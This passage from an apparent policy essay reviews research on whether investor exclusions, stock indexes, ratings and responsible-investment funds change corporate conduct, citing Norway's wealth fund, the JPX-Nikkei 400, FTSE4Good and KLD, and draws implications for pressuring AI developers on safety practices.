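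On the other hand, the 14 per cent leaves out companies that reformed to avoid exclusion. The Council could recommend placing a company under observation, which served as a formal warning. Observation ended for 12 companies between 2015 and 2025. The fund excluded two of them, and the other ten came off the watch list because the Council no longer considered the risk unacceptable. This suggests that threatening exclusion may work, though these companies have no comparison group either. Many exclusions were also recent. The coal rule dates from 2016, so coal companies had at most about five years to change before the study ended.

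Even a good comparison group would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose researchers matched each of the 189 excluded companies with a similar one that the fund had kept, and 14 per cent of the matched companies reformed. The excluded companies' true reform rate would have to be about 25 per cent for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This gap of 11 percentage points is the study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would reliably find. In a study of nine AI developers, the gap would have to be far larger.

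Berle and colleagues found that, at any given time, a company excluded for its conduct was more than twice as likely to leave the exclusion list as one excluded for its product. A clothing manufacturer can stop abusing its workers and still make clothes, but a coal company would have to give up its main business.

Based on the reasons listed for each readmission, only three of the 75 companies excluded over coal were readmitted, compared with ten of the 26 weapons makers. (The list names 32 companies, more than the headline count of 26, so these rates are rough.) Readmission seems to depend mostly on how much of a company's business relies on what investors object to. Raytheon, for example, could stop making cluster munitions because they were a small part of its business. Reform on one count may not be enough. General Dynamics, Thales and BAE Systems are among the ten readmitted weapons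 makers, yet all three are on the current list of excluded weapons makers in MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

Refusing to own any AI developer therefore resembles the coal rule. But if investors exclude only developers that release models without outside testing, those developers could meet the requirement within months.

Companies that need money may be more likely to reform. More than half of the readmitted companies that were still listed went on to issue new shares, compared with 37 per cent of those still excluded. Companies with fast-growing revenue were also somewhat more likely to be readmitted. Berle and colleagues call these results suggestive because they had so few readmissions to study.

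### A study that found reform

Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective in changing the behavior*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about the same fund. They compared greenhouse gas emissions, divided by assets, before and after exclusion at 156 companies that the fund excluded between 2000 and 2019. They also matched these companies with others of similar size, debt and growth, some of which the fund still owned. Emissions fell after exclusion, and by more than at the matched companies. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores rose, as did spending on research and on plant and equipment. The changes were larger in countries where more people regard climate change as a serious threat. When they repeated the analysis as if each exclusion had happened five years earlier, the effect disappeared, as we would expect if the exclusions were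 responsible.

This study has the comparison group that the 14 per cent figure lacks, but it has serious problems. The matching does not account for how much each company was emitting beforehand. If the fund tended to exclude companies in unusually dirty years, their emissions would probably have fallen towards normal anyway. Dividing emissions by assets can also mislead when companies are investing more, since a company that builds a new factory can lower its ratio without cutting its emissions. Emissions data are missing for many of the companies, and higher ESG scores are weak evidence of reform because, as Bams and van der Kroft found, such scores follow promises more closely than results. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with some of its figures left blank. It gives some reason to think that exclusion can change conduct, but it shouldn't outweigh the lack of any lasting effect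 on share prices.

### Excluding whole industries

Even a fund worth $2.3 trillion may be too small to have an effect alone. Many investors avoid alcohol, tobacco, gambling, guns and fossil fuels, so a combined effect should be easiest to find in those industries. In *Does ESG Negative Screening Work?*, Eccles, Rajgopal and Xie looked for this effect in data since 2000.

Institutions owned less of these companies than of others. But the gap disappeared when Eccles and colleagues compared each company with one outside the industry that had similar size, profits, age, risk and other features. So institutions may have been avoiding a type of company that they would avoid in any industry. Eccles and colleagues also compared Tobin's Q, which measures how highly the market values a company relative to its assets. Companies in the excluded industries had a higher Tobin's Q than their matches, mainly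 because of oil and gas. The difference was not significant for alcohol, tobacco and gambling alone. Moving into an excluded industry also had no apparent effect on a company's valuation.

An earlier study by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009) found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks were cheap and earned high returns. Eccles and colleagues suggest that its publication may have led investors to buy these stocks until they were no longer cheap. Eccles and colleagues also included oil and gas, which the earlier study left out. The disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on any single estimate, since the result depends heavily on which companies researchers compare.

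Researchers found that companies in the excluded industries paid more for new debt, but not for new equity. If lenders charged more because they objected to these industries, refusing to lend to AI developers may influence them more than refusing to buy their shares. But lenders may instead have charged more because tobacco and coal companies face a high risk of lawsuits and regulation.

### What firms do when capital becomes more expensive

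Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) that exclusion could do harm if it achieves its aim of raising a company's cost of capital. They studied more than 3,000 large companies from 2002 to 2020 and sorted them by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. To see how companies react when financing becomes more or less expensive, they used events such as industry slumps and financial distress, which change the cost of capital much more than screening does.

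The dirtiest fifth of companies polluted more per dollar of revenue when capital became more expensive, and less when it became cheaper. The cleanest fifth barely changed in either case because they had so little pollution left to cut. The average company in the dirtiest fifth emitted roughly 260 times as much per dollar of revenue as the average company in the cleanest. Moving money from dirty companies to clean ones could therefore make the dirty ones pollute more per dollar of revenue, with little improvement from the clean ones.

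A higher cost of capital makes companies favour projects that pay off soon. Suppose a power company can spend $100 million on cleaner equipment that will save it $9 million a year indefinitely. If its investors require 8 per cent, the savings are worth $112.5 million and it should buy the equipment. If they require 10 per cent, the savings are worth only $90 million, so it keeps running the old plant.

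This is a stronger argument against blanket exclusion than the finding that exclusion has little effect, because it implies that a bigger campaign would make things worse. But Hartzmark and Shue measured what happens to companies in trouble. A slump also reduces demand and distracts managers, so excluded companies that are otherwise healthy may respond differently. The argument also doesn't apply to tilting, which, unlike a slump, gives companies a reason to clean up.

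An AI developer that ran short of money might likewise cut safety research that would take three years to produce results, and release the models it already had. It might also train fewer and smaller models, which some people would consider worth the extra carelessness.

### The exclusion of companies with unequal votes

In 2017, two index companies excluded firms because of how they were governed. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had gone public that March with shares that gave outside investors no votes. Large investors complained that index funds would have to buy the shares. In July, FTSE Russell announced that companies in developed markets would need to have more than 5 per cent of their votes in public hands, and gave existing members of its indexes five years to comply. S&P Dow Jones went further and barred any new company with more than one class of voting shares from the S&P 500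 and its two indexes of smaller American companies. It exempted companies already in those indexes, including Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta).

Founders mostly accepted exclusion. Snap kept its non-voting shares. Lyft, Pinterest and Airbnb all went public in the next few years with founders' shares carrying 20 votes each. In September 2017, Facebook abandoned a plan to issue non-voting shares, but S&P had already exempted it from exclusion. Shareholders had sued to stop the plan, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify within days.

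S&P dropped its rule in April 2023, and Airbnb joined the S&P 500 that September without giving its public shareholders equal votes. FTSE Russell's much weaker requirement lasted longer. If S&P had kept its rule, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could join the S&P 500 today without changing its share structure.

The S&P rule was well designed in one respect, because a founder could meet it with a single decision before going public. It seems to have failed because founders valued control more than the extra demand from index funds. The exemption also gave the most powerful companies with unequal votes no reason to change. The rule also made S&P's own index less useful, since an index of large American companies is meant to include the largest ones. An investor who demands that AI founders give up control can expect the same resistance, and would probably have more success asking for outside testing.

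### The case for excluding companies anyway

Defenders of exclusion often say that its purpose is to stigmatise a company or an industry, so that customers, recruits and politicians turn against it, and not to lower share prices. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury made this argument about fossil fuels in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013). They expected divestment to have little direct effect on oil companies' finances but thought that stigma could do real damage. Restrictive laws followed almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa.

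That pattern is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that divestment caused the laws. Public anger about apartheid or lung cancer could have led to both. Failed campaigns are also less likely to be remembered and reviewed.

Walmart is the best-known case of a company reacting to being publicly named. Ola Mestad, who later chaired the Council on Ethics, told El País (*Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros*, 2026) that the Council had asked Walmart about abuses in its supply chains on three continents and got no answer. After the fund announced the exclusion in 2006, Walmart's executives read about it on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, then called Norway's ambassador in Washington and asked to meet the finance minister. The fund lifted the exclusion 13 years later. By then, Walmart had settled its labour lawsuits and set up supplier audits.

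The calls show that Walmart's executives cared about being on the list, but not why the company reformed. Consumers were threatening boycotts, and Walmart had taken out full-page newspaper advertisements in January 2005, well before the exclusion, to answer its critics.

An exclusion should carry more stigma if other investors follow it. The GlobalCapital editorial *Norway faces up to the price of principles* claims that the Council's work guides hundreds of other investors. Berle and colleagues found that all the larger Norwegian banks and pension funds follow the fund's exclusions, but they couldn't tell how many foreign investors do, because so few publish their exclusion lists.

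Exclusion also has political effects on the investor. In 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested, and some American senators wanted the fund's New York staff to lose their visas. Weeks later, Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions, although the government denied that it was worried about upsetting the United States. The fund has made no ethics-based divestments since, according to MyJoyOnline.

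In October 2026 a government commission proposed ending the Council's right to recommend exclusions. It also proposed letting financial considerations override ethical ones (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). The Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, says he will resign if the government agrees to end the Council's right to recommend exclusions (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026). The government expects to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

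Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg cautioned that excluding one of the fund's largest holdings would matter far more than it once did, because ten companies, mostly American technology giants, now account for more than 20 per cent of the value of its shares. A fund loses almost nothing by excluding a small maker of cluster munitions, but excluding Alphabet over Google DeepMind's safety practices would be a large financial risk, and Washington would probably object to that as well.

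Some investors would exclude a harmful company even if they were certain that excluding it would make no difference, because they don't want to profit from the harm. This was the Norwegian fund's original reason. The committee that drew up its first guidelines argued that owning shares in a company can make investors complicit in gross wrongdoing they could have expected. The evidence on share prices and readmissions doesn't count against this reason, because it doesn't depend on how the company responds.

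Exclusion can be expensive, though. If excluded companies keep earning an extra 5 per cent a year, that money goes to other investors instead of those who refuse to own them. The argument also depends on the harm being foreseeable. The committee didn't think investors were complicit in harm they couldn't reasonably have known about, or in matters the company had little control over. Tobacco shareholders know that smoking kills, but experts disagree about the risk from AI, so the case for refusing an AI developer's profits is stronger if the developer has ignored specific warnings about its own models.

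## What happened when indexes and ratings singled out the best firms

Investors can also single out the best companies and leave the rest to compete for a place among them. A stock index is convenient for this because it is already a published list and many funds buy whatever is on it. American founders turned down a place in the S&P 500 when it meant giving up control of their companies, but managers in Japan worked hard to get into an index they could join by becoming more profitable.

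### Japan's list of its best-run companies

Return on equity is a company's yearly profit divided by the book value of its shareholders' stake. In 2012 it averaged 5.3 per cent at large Japanese companies, about a quarter of the American figure, and Shinzo Abe's government wanted it to rise. Managers had little personal reason to raise it. Japanese investors seldom voted against them, and Chattopadhyay, Shaffer and Wang found in *Governance through Shame and Aspiration* (2019) that when a company's share price doubled, its executives' pay rose by only about 4 per cent.

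In January 2014 the Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the media company Nikkei launched the JPX-Nikkei 400, an index of the country's 400 "best-run" large companies. The exchange sets aside recent listings and persistent loss-makers, takes the 1,000 largest of the most heavily traded companies that remain, and gives each one a score:

0.4 × rank on return on equity + 0.4 × rank on operating profit + 0.2 × rank on market value

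Return on equity is a three-year average, and operating profit is a three-year total. Companies are ranked on each measure, with 1 as the best rank, and the 400 with the lowest combined scores get in. Return on equity counts twice as much as market value, so climbing 100 places on the first helps a company as much as climbing 200 on the second. The exchange can make up to ten adjustments a year for governance and disclosure, but everything else comes from public accounts and share prices, so a finance director could work out roughly where the company stood.

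The formula measures profitability, which the designers took as a sign of good governance, so a profitable company could qualify even if its board consisted entirely of its own executives.

The index soon became prestigious. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, the largest pension fund in the world, adopted it as one of its benchmarks. Newspapers reported which companies joined and left each August, and people in the markets called the index "the shame index". After Amada, a 68-year-old toolmaking company, missed the first list, its president announced that it would use its capital better, return more to shareholders and appoint independent directors.

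Announcements like Amada's are easy to make, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked at what companies later earned. The exchange doesn't publish its rankings, so the researchers rebuilt them from the formula, and a place in their top 400 explained 87 per cent of the variation in actual membership. They reasoned that managers near the cut-off had the most to gain from extra effort, because a company in 50th place was safe and one in 750th had almost no chance. They therefore compared companies ranked 301 to 500 with companies ranked 501 to 800.

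Higher-ranked companies may earn more anyway, so a gap between the two groups after 2014 would be weak evidence that the index had an effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore applied the formula to 2010–2012, before the index existed, and compared the gap in those years with the gap in 2014–2016. They left out 2013 because managers had only three months to react to the first list.

Return on equity rose by 1.8 percentage points in the lower group, perhaps because of other reforms at the time, and by 2.8 points more than that in the group near the cut-off. Adjusting for the year and for differences in size, debt, growth, cash and current profitability reduced the extra rise to 2.4 points. Companies near the cut-off had been earning a return on equity of just under 6 per cent, so the extra rise was about 40 per cent of their earlier return.

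Several checks support the view that the index caused the rise. The same comparison showed no effect in five earlier periods, going back to 1994, or among smaller companies that weren't eligible for the index. Companies ranked 1 to 300 did no better than those ranked 501 to 800, which is hard to explain if a change in the economy had favoured more profitable companies. This result also means that the companies at the top had little reason to improve.

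### Status or money

Managers might have wanted a place in the index for the prestige, but also because they hoped funds would buy the shares and push up the price. Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for benefits of membership by comparing members and non-members ranked between 351 and 450, where a small difference in score decided who got in. They found no clear gain in sales, executive pay, ease of trading or market value.

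With only 299 observations, this test could detect only large benefits. The estimates cannot rule out a 10 per cent rise in market value, far more than most of the models of exclusion predict. Investors' use of the index is better evidence that little money was at stake. The pension fund tied only about 6 per cent of its Japanese shares to the JPX-Nikkei 400, compared with 74 per cent to the much broader Topix index. When the Bank of Japan bought index funds to stimulate the economy, 4 per cent of its purchases went to funds that tracked the JPX-Nikkei 400.

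Companies that joined or left the index did appear in more press articles between July and September, about 36 more than similar companies whose status stayed the same. The increase was equal to 82 per cent of the usual coverage of companies near the cut-off, though the estimate is imprecise.

Managers may still have expected financial benefits that never came. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known stock index, to test whether managers were motivated by that expectation or by a desire for status. Shares in Nikkei 225 companies were already the easiest in Japan to trade, so these companies had less to gain financially from joining the JPX-Nikkei 400. They were also famous, and newspapers gave far more coverage when one of them joined or left the JPX-Nikkei 400. Nikkei 225 companies should therefore have responded more than other companies if managers wanted status,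 and less if they wanted money.

Near the cut-off, its members raised return on equity by about 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for other companies. The 3.8-point difference isn't statistically significant in the main sample, where a gap that large would turn up by chance about 13 per cent of the time. It becomes significant when the comparison group includes more companies.

Status is probably part of the explanation, but this test is weaker than the main result. Before the index existed, Nikkei 225 companies near the cut-off earned unusually low returns given their other characteristics, so they may have had more room to improve. The 1.4-point rise at less famous companies could also mean that some managers were hoping for cheaper capital.

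### What the Japanese companies cut

Most of the improvement came from higher profit margins. Companies near the cut-off also paid out more to shareholders. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no sign that these companies made their accounts look better than they were, cut jobs or held down wages.

They did cut spending on research and development, by about 0.11 per cent of sales, or 7 per cent of its previous level. This accounts for roughly 15 per cent of the gain in margins. The cut might have been sensible if the companies had been wasting money on research, and their market values rose slightly. But research spending lowers this year's profit and pays off years later, so a formula based on recent profit gives managers a reason to cut good projects along with bad ones.

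The evidence for the cut in research spending is tentative, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. In a summary of an earlier draft, Wang, Chattopadhyay and Shaffer reported no detectable change in research spending and a smaller, 1.9-point rise in return on equity. The later result may reflect managers cutting research after they had made easier savings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues see this as a danger if the competition goes on for long, but the study ends in 2016, too early to tell. Bloomberg's *Shame, Prestige Drive Returns at Some of Japan's Biggest Firms* reported that members' return on equity had been volatile since the years covered by an early draft, and that the index had not outperformed Topix.

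An AI developer that moved safety staff from research to preparing the documents that raters count would be making a similar trade. The Japanese government at least wanted to raise return on equity itself, whereas safety documents are further removed from what the public wants from an AI developer, which is fewer and smaller accidents.

### Raising the standard at FTSE4Good

The index company FTSE launched FTSE4Good in 2001. Its members have to meet set social and environmental standards, so one company can join without pushing another out. FTSE raises the standards over time, and it warns members that fall short, tells them what to change and gives them time to do it. By contrast, S&P exempted existing members from its rule on unequal votes.

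In 2002, FTSE tightened its index's rules on environmental management. *Change for Good* (Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova, 2011) compared 388 members that didn't meet the new rules, and had until 2005 to do so, with 658 companies that also fell short but weren't in the index. FTSE didn't contact the non-members, and they had no membership to lose. By 2005, 49 per cent of the members met the new rules, compared with 23 per cent of the non-members. If the members had improved only as often as the non-members, about 100 fewer would have complied.

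But the two groups were very different to begin with. FTSE classed 49 per cent of the non-members as high-risk businesses, such as chemicals and oil, compared with 5 per cent of the members. A high-risk company needed a detailed policy, a management system and a public report, while a low-risk company needed only a published policy with at least one commitment. Mackenzie and colleagues still found a strong effect after adjusting for risk, industry and country, but the sample included only 21 high-risk members, which makes that adjustment less reliable.

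Many of the non-members also had no prospect of joining soon. Meeting the environmental rules wouldn't have been enough for 426 of the 658, because they failed FTSE's separate standard on how companies treat their stakeholders. The 26-point gap therefore doesn't show that companies work harder to keep a place than to win one.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Slager and Chapple studied how 254 European companies at high risk of encountering bribery responded, from 2007 to 2010, to anti-bribery rules that FTSE4Good had announced in 2006. The odds of meeting the index's standards the following year were 2.9 times as high for companies that faced removal as for those that didn't. Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is. For a company with a 40 per cent chance of complying, odds 2.9 times as high would mean a chance of about 66 per cent.

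Companies that advertised their membership in their reports had odds nearly six times as high. Advertising may make managers more careful to keep their membership, because a company that has printed the FTSE4Good logo in its annual report would be embarrassed to lose it. However, only members could advertise, and the comparison included companies outside the index, which by definition failed at least one requirement. Some of the difference is probably due to members already meeting the requirements.

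Slager and Chapple also read more than 500 emails between FTSE and the companies. Companies that had a moderate amount of contact with FTSE, lasting roughly seven to 15 months, later had better anti-bribery practices, but those with very little or a great deal of contact did not. The most reluctant companies may have taken the longest to persuade, so long conversations aren't necessarily harmful.

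FTSE combined its threats with advice, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Rodionova, in *Engaging on corporate social responsibility*, tried to separate their effects for three sets of FTSE4Good standards. For environmental management, both had an effect, and the advice seemed to work better when companies felt more threatened. For bribery, the two worked independently, and for climate change, the advice appeared to matter more than the threat. Slager, Gond and Crilly, in *Reactivity to Sustainability Metrics*, also found that the response depended on a combination of dialogue, motivation and the company's capacity to change. An investor who only publishes a list probably won't get the results that FTSE got with a list and staff who answered questions about it.

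It is also unclear how much the new policies changed what companies did. Collison, Cobb and colleagues (2009), in *FTSE4Good*, surveyed and interviewed people at member companies. All the interviewees said peer pressure encouraged top managers to keep their companies' membership, but the effect on conduct was limited and mostly confined to reporting. Rodionova offers some evidence that companies that met the climate standards later cut their greenhouse gas emissions. However, companies already planning to cut emissions would have found the standards easier to meet.

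FTSE Russell, as the index company is now called, has kept raising the standards. After a consultation in 2020, it warned 208 companies that they could lose their places over climate change, according to Global Trading's *FTSE Russell threatens to expel 208 companies from FTSE4Good*. Mayer Brown's *Climate performance* (2023) reports that it removed 34 companies for failing its climate standards. The difference of 174 is not a reliable count of companies that improved because of the warning, since the 34 may not all have been among the 208, and some of the companies that stayed would have improved without a warning.

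### Companies with poor ratings

A rating agency can grade every company it covers, including those that would never make a list of the best. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied the environmental ratings that the American agency KLD sold to responsible investors. KLD had recently added hundreds of companies to its coverage, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare how companies behaved before and after their first rating. They measured each company's toxic emissions, a much more direct measure of harm than the company policies and reports that FTSE4Good assessed.

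Companies with poor ratings improved more than other companies. The difference was largest where improvement was cheap, and in closely regulated industries, where a bad reputation could lead to trouble with officials. As with the companies that Norway excluded, some of the improvement may only have been a return to normal after a year of unusually high pollution. But that is less likely to explain why the difference was larger where improvement was cheap or regulation was close.

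Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley reached a somewhat different conclusion by studying companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004, in industries such as chemicals, mining and electricity. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, these companies cut their toxic emissions whatever rating they received, and by more when KLD also rated more of their peers. Some unrated companies also cut emissions when their peers had ratings. Embarrassment at a bad grade can't explain all of this. Managers may also cut emissions because they know somebody is measuring, or because they don't want to fall behind competitors that are cutting theirs.

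Both studies suggest that a rating agency should cover the whole industry. If it graded only the AI developers that answered its questions, the others could avoid comparison by not answering.

### Winning a place and losing one

A list of the best companies also embarrasses those it leaves out, so companies may try to improve either to join it or to avoid being dropped. The Japanese study gives the cleanest comparison of these two motives. Companies ranked 301 to 400 were mostly in the index and at risk of falling out, while those ranked 401 to 500 were mostly outside and had a chance of getting in. If managers feared losing a place much more than they wanted to win one, the first group should have improved more. Return on equity rose by 2.7 points in the first group and 2.4 points in the second, a difference well within the margin of error.

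Some companies just outside the index had been members the year before, so they may have been trying to regain a place they had lost. Even so, there is little evidence that the threat of removal motivated companies more than the prospect of admission. How close a company was to the cut-off mattered more than which side it was on.

Exclusion embarrasses a company only if people expected it to be included, so an obscure polluter gets no bad press for failing to win a clean production award. Several Japanese newspapers ran stories when FTSE4Good removed Toyota in 2007 over labour rights, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. They also found that FTSE's pressure worked much better on companies that resembled typical members than on others.

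Nearly everyone who follows AI knows the leading developers, so people would notice if one were missing from a list of the safest. The omission would most embarrass a developer that presents itself as careful, since it would have a reputation to lose. A developer whose customers and staff don't expect much caution could ignore the list, or even boast about being left off it. Such a list might therefore put the most pressure on developers that are already relatively careful.

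### The conditions for AI developers

The Japanese index used a public formula and a cut-off that many companies could reach. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a company near the cut-off would have fallen 83 places, on average, without the extra 2.4 points of return on equity. Because the 1,000 companies were ranked so closely together, a modest improvement moved a company past dozens of rivals, and a company could lose its place simply by not improving.

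In Japan, about 200 companies a year were close enough to the cut-off to have a strong reason to compete. Nine AI developers can't be packed together that closely, and with a list of three, there might be only one or two near the cut-off, or none. Suppose a rater scores the nine out of 100 and lists the top three. If the third scores 70, the fourth 52 and the rest below 45, the fourth has to gain more than 18 points to get in. A developer that gained ten points through a year of hard work would still be off the list, and the top three could relax. The order might stay the same for years, which would give reporters less to write about with each new edition.

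A fixed standard like FTSE4Good's would suit a field as small as AI development better, because it does not depend on how many companies compete. The rater could raise the standard every year to keep companies that had passed from relaxing. FTSE gave members three years to meet its environmental rules, but AI models change so quickly that a rater would need to set deadlines in months.

A rater would also have to make the standard predictable. Japanese managers could calculate their own scores, whereas safety ratings of AI developers rest partly on experts' judgement. A developer that can't tell whether a new testing policy would raise its grade from a C to a B has less reason to adopt the policy. But a precise formula is easier to exploit, especially when much safety work is hidden from outsiders. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the full criteria and have experts check whether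 a developer actually meets them. FTSE's practice of talking to companies would be easier with nine developers than it was with 388 companies.

AI developers already get so much press attention that a rater may have less influence by generating more of it. Thirty-six extra articles nearly doubled the summer coverage of a typical Japanese company near the cut-off. OpenAI can get more than that by announcing a product, so a poor grade may be forgotten within a day. The grade might have a longer effect if an organisation that developers depend on took it seriously, as the pension fund did in Japan. If a government department used the ratings when it bought AI systems, for example, managers would have a reason to remember them.

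The cases differ most in what companies had to give up. Higher returns on equity benefited the Japanese companies' own shareholders, and many managers could achieve them by reducing waste they had tolerated for years. FTSE4Good mostly required policies, management systems and reports, which cost large companies little. KLD's ratings had the most effect where cutting pollution was cheap. An AI developer could plausibly publish its test results or give outside evaluators a few more weeks with a model to earn a respected rating. These studies give little reason to expect that it would accept the $2 billion delay in the earlier example for a rating alone.

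## What responsible-investment funds change in the firms they hold

An index or a rating influences a company mainly through its reputation. A responsible-investment fund also owns shares, so it can reward good conduct with money, vote at annual meetings and ask managers for changes. For *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023), Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues read the prospectuses and reports of 134 American funds. All of them claimed to choose companies with good environmental and social conduct, and 108 (81 per cent) also claimed to engage with companies to improve it.

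Companies held by a responsible-investment fund may pollute less than others because the fund made them cleaner (a treatment effect) or because it bought companies that were already clean (a selection effect). Heath and colleagues estimated the two effects separately.

### What the funds buy

Heath and colleagues counted a fund as responsible if it described itself that way in Bloomberg or Morningstar data, or if it was on the membership list of US SIF, an American association of sustainable investors. By 2019 there were 602 such funds, with about $240 billion in total. They also collected 18 measures of companies' conduct from 2010 to 2019. Seven were environmental, mostly from companies' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. Seven were employee ratings from the website Glassdoor, two counted serious workplace injuries, and two covered board diversity.

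Companies that responsible funds favoured polluted less. When these funds together owned an extra 0.66 per cent of a company (one standard deviation), its pollution per dollar of sales was about 48 per cent lower. The share of women on its board was also 0.6 percentage points higher; the average share was 16 per cent.

Running 18 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives a 60 per cent chance of at least one false positive if no real links exist. Heath and colleagues corrected for this, and seven of their 18 links remained significant, three of them only at the 10 per cent level. They included links to total pollution, hospital injuries and women on boards, but to only one of the seven Glassdoor ratings. There is good evidence that these funds pick cleaner companies, and weaker evidence that they pick better employers.

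Responsible funds didn't seem to look for companies that were improving, although they should under the theory of tilting. Heath and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by their current conduct, and again by how much it had changed over the past year. A responsible fund was 3.3 percentage points more likely to own a company for each fifth higher the company ranked on employees' overall rating, but 1.1 points less likely for each fifth higher it ranked on improvement in that rating. The pattern was similar for the number of actions companies took to prevent pollution. For pollution itself and for women on boards, improvement made no detectable difference to ownership.

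A company can still gain by improving. Suppose better treatment of staff moves it up one fifth in the employee ratings, and from the middle fifth to the top fifth of companies ranked by improvement. By these estimates, its chance of attracting a responsible fund rises by 3.3 points because of its new level and falls by 2.2 because it got there recently. The net gain in the first year is 1.1 points, about a third of the full reward, and the company gets the rest once its ratings settle at the new level. But a company that improves and remains in the bottom fifth gets no reward.

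Fund managers have a commercial reason to avoid partly reformed polluters. Savers move money towards funds with high sustainability ratings, and those ratings depend on the current scores of the companies in the fund, so buying such a polluter would lower the fund's rating. A fund that chose AI developers by safety grade would have the same reason to avoid one that had improved from an F to a D, even if that improvement had reduced risk more than anything the top-rated developer did that year.

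### What happens when the funds get more money

To measure how responsible-investment funds affect companies, Heath and colleagues needed some companies to receive more money from these funds for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. They used Morningstar's star ratings. Morningstar ranks the funds in each investment category by risk-adjusted returns over the past three, five and ten years, and gives them between one and five stars. Two funds with almost identical returns can fall on either side of a cut-off and get different ratings. Savers pay attention to the stars, so the fund just above the cut-off attracts more money.

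Heath and colleagues matched each responsible fund with up to three ordinary funds that had one star fewer but were in the same category, of similar size, and within half a percentage point on past returns. Three-year returns averaged 10.8 per cent for the responsible funds and 10.7 per cent for the others. After the ratings came out, the assets of the funds with the extra star rose by about 26 per cent relative to those of the matched funds (22.9 per cent in logarithms). When the responsible funds were matched with ordinary funds that had the same number of stars, the gap was under 1 per cent. The extra star, rather than a general fashion for responsible funds, was therefore the likely cause.

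Heath and colleagues then worked out which companies the money reached. Funds generally spread new money over their existing holdings in the same proportions as before. If a fund owned 0.2 per cent of a company before the fund got its star, a 22.9 per cent rise in its assets would lead it to buy about another 0.046 per cent. They added up these predicted purchases for every company in every year, then compared how conduct changed at companies due to receive more money and companies due to receive less.

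None of the 18 outcomes changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Pollution rose slightly at companies that received more money from responsible-investment funds, but chance could easily explain that. For the four outcomes examined most closely, results were much the same two and three years later, and funds that claimed to engage with companies did no better than funds that didn't.

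The share of women on boards came closest to being an exception. It rose by 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra money, equivalent to one more woman for every 25 boards of ten people. If the funds had no effect, a result like this would turn up by chance about once in 250 tries. Correcting for multiple tests raised that probability to about 40 per cent. This was a severe adjustment, since the simplest method, multiplying the original probability by 18, gives about 7 per cent. The funds may well have had a small effect here.

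Extra money didn't lead to more shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues either. A fund's small size is a poor excuse, because any shareholder who has held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can file one. The proposals that did reach a vote were slightly less likely to pass. Shareholders often withdraw a proposal once managers privately agree to do some of what it asks, but Heath and colleagues found no increase in withdrawals.

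In *Is corporate social responsibility sufficient enough to explain the investment by socially responsible funds?*, Tosun (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion using responsibility scores from KLD, the agency whose environmental ratings appeared to reduce toxic emissions. A company's score rose after responsible funds bought more of its shares, and rose further if the funds' own policies put more weight on social responsibility. But the sample had only 32 funds, and a fund may buy a company's shares because it expects the score to rise. When Heath and colleagues repeated their test with KLD scores, the money that funds received after gaining an extra star barely changed companies' social scores and slightly lowered their environmental ones. Their evidence deserves more weight because the stars were unrelated to what the companies were about to do.

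### How small a change the study could detect

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study would have detected one, so Heath and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable effect for each outcome, equal to about 2.8 times the standard error. For total pollution, the standard error was 0.064 on a logarithmic scale, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.18, or a fall of 17 per cent. The minimum was about 11 per cent for the number of pollution-prevention actions and 0.4 percentage points for the share of women on boards.

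A true 10 per cent cut in pollution would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of showing up as statistically significant. But the estimate pointed towards more pollution, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 24 per cent, so a large cut is unlikely.

A more serious limit is how little money was involved. The responsible funds together owned an average of 0.27 per cent of a company, and in half the cases 0.05 per cent or less. If every fund had received the extra money that came with a star, their average combined stake would have risen to about 0.34 per cent, which is another $7 million of shares in a company worth $10 billion. In the worked example of portfolio choice, that increase would lower the company's required return by about three hundredths of a basis point, a change too small for any manager to notice, let alone respond to by cleaning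 up a factory.

So the study is good evidence that small additions to small stakes change very little, but it doesn't show what would happen if responsible funds owned a tenth of a company. Heath and colleagues plotted companies in which these funds owned as much as 8 per cent, and found that the companies' conduct changed no differently over the next year than that of other companies, but this comparison has the selection problem that the star ratings were meant to avoid.

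A star also brings a fund more money without giving it more staff to talk to companies. If a fund had already used its shares to persuade a company to cut its emissions, buying more of those shares the next year might add nothing, and the study would record no effect. The effect of extra money matters to a saver considering a responsible fund, but someone deciding whether investors should talk to AI developers needs evidence about the effect of talking.

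### Who counts as a responsible investor

Some researchers have concluded that responsible investors don't even choose better companies. Researchers disagree partly because they differ on which investors to count as responsible. More than 5,000 institutions, managing about $128 trillion, have signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed pledge to consider environmental, social and governance issues. They manage over 500 times as much money as the American funds that Heath and colleagues studied. A large asset manager can sign the pledge even if most of its funds make no ethical claims to their savers.

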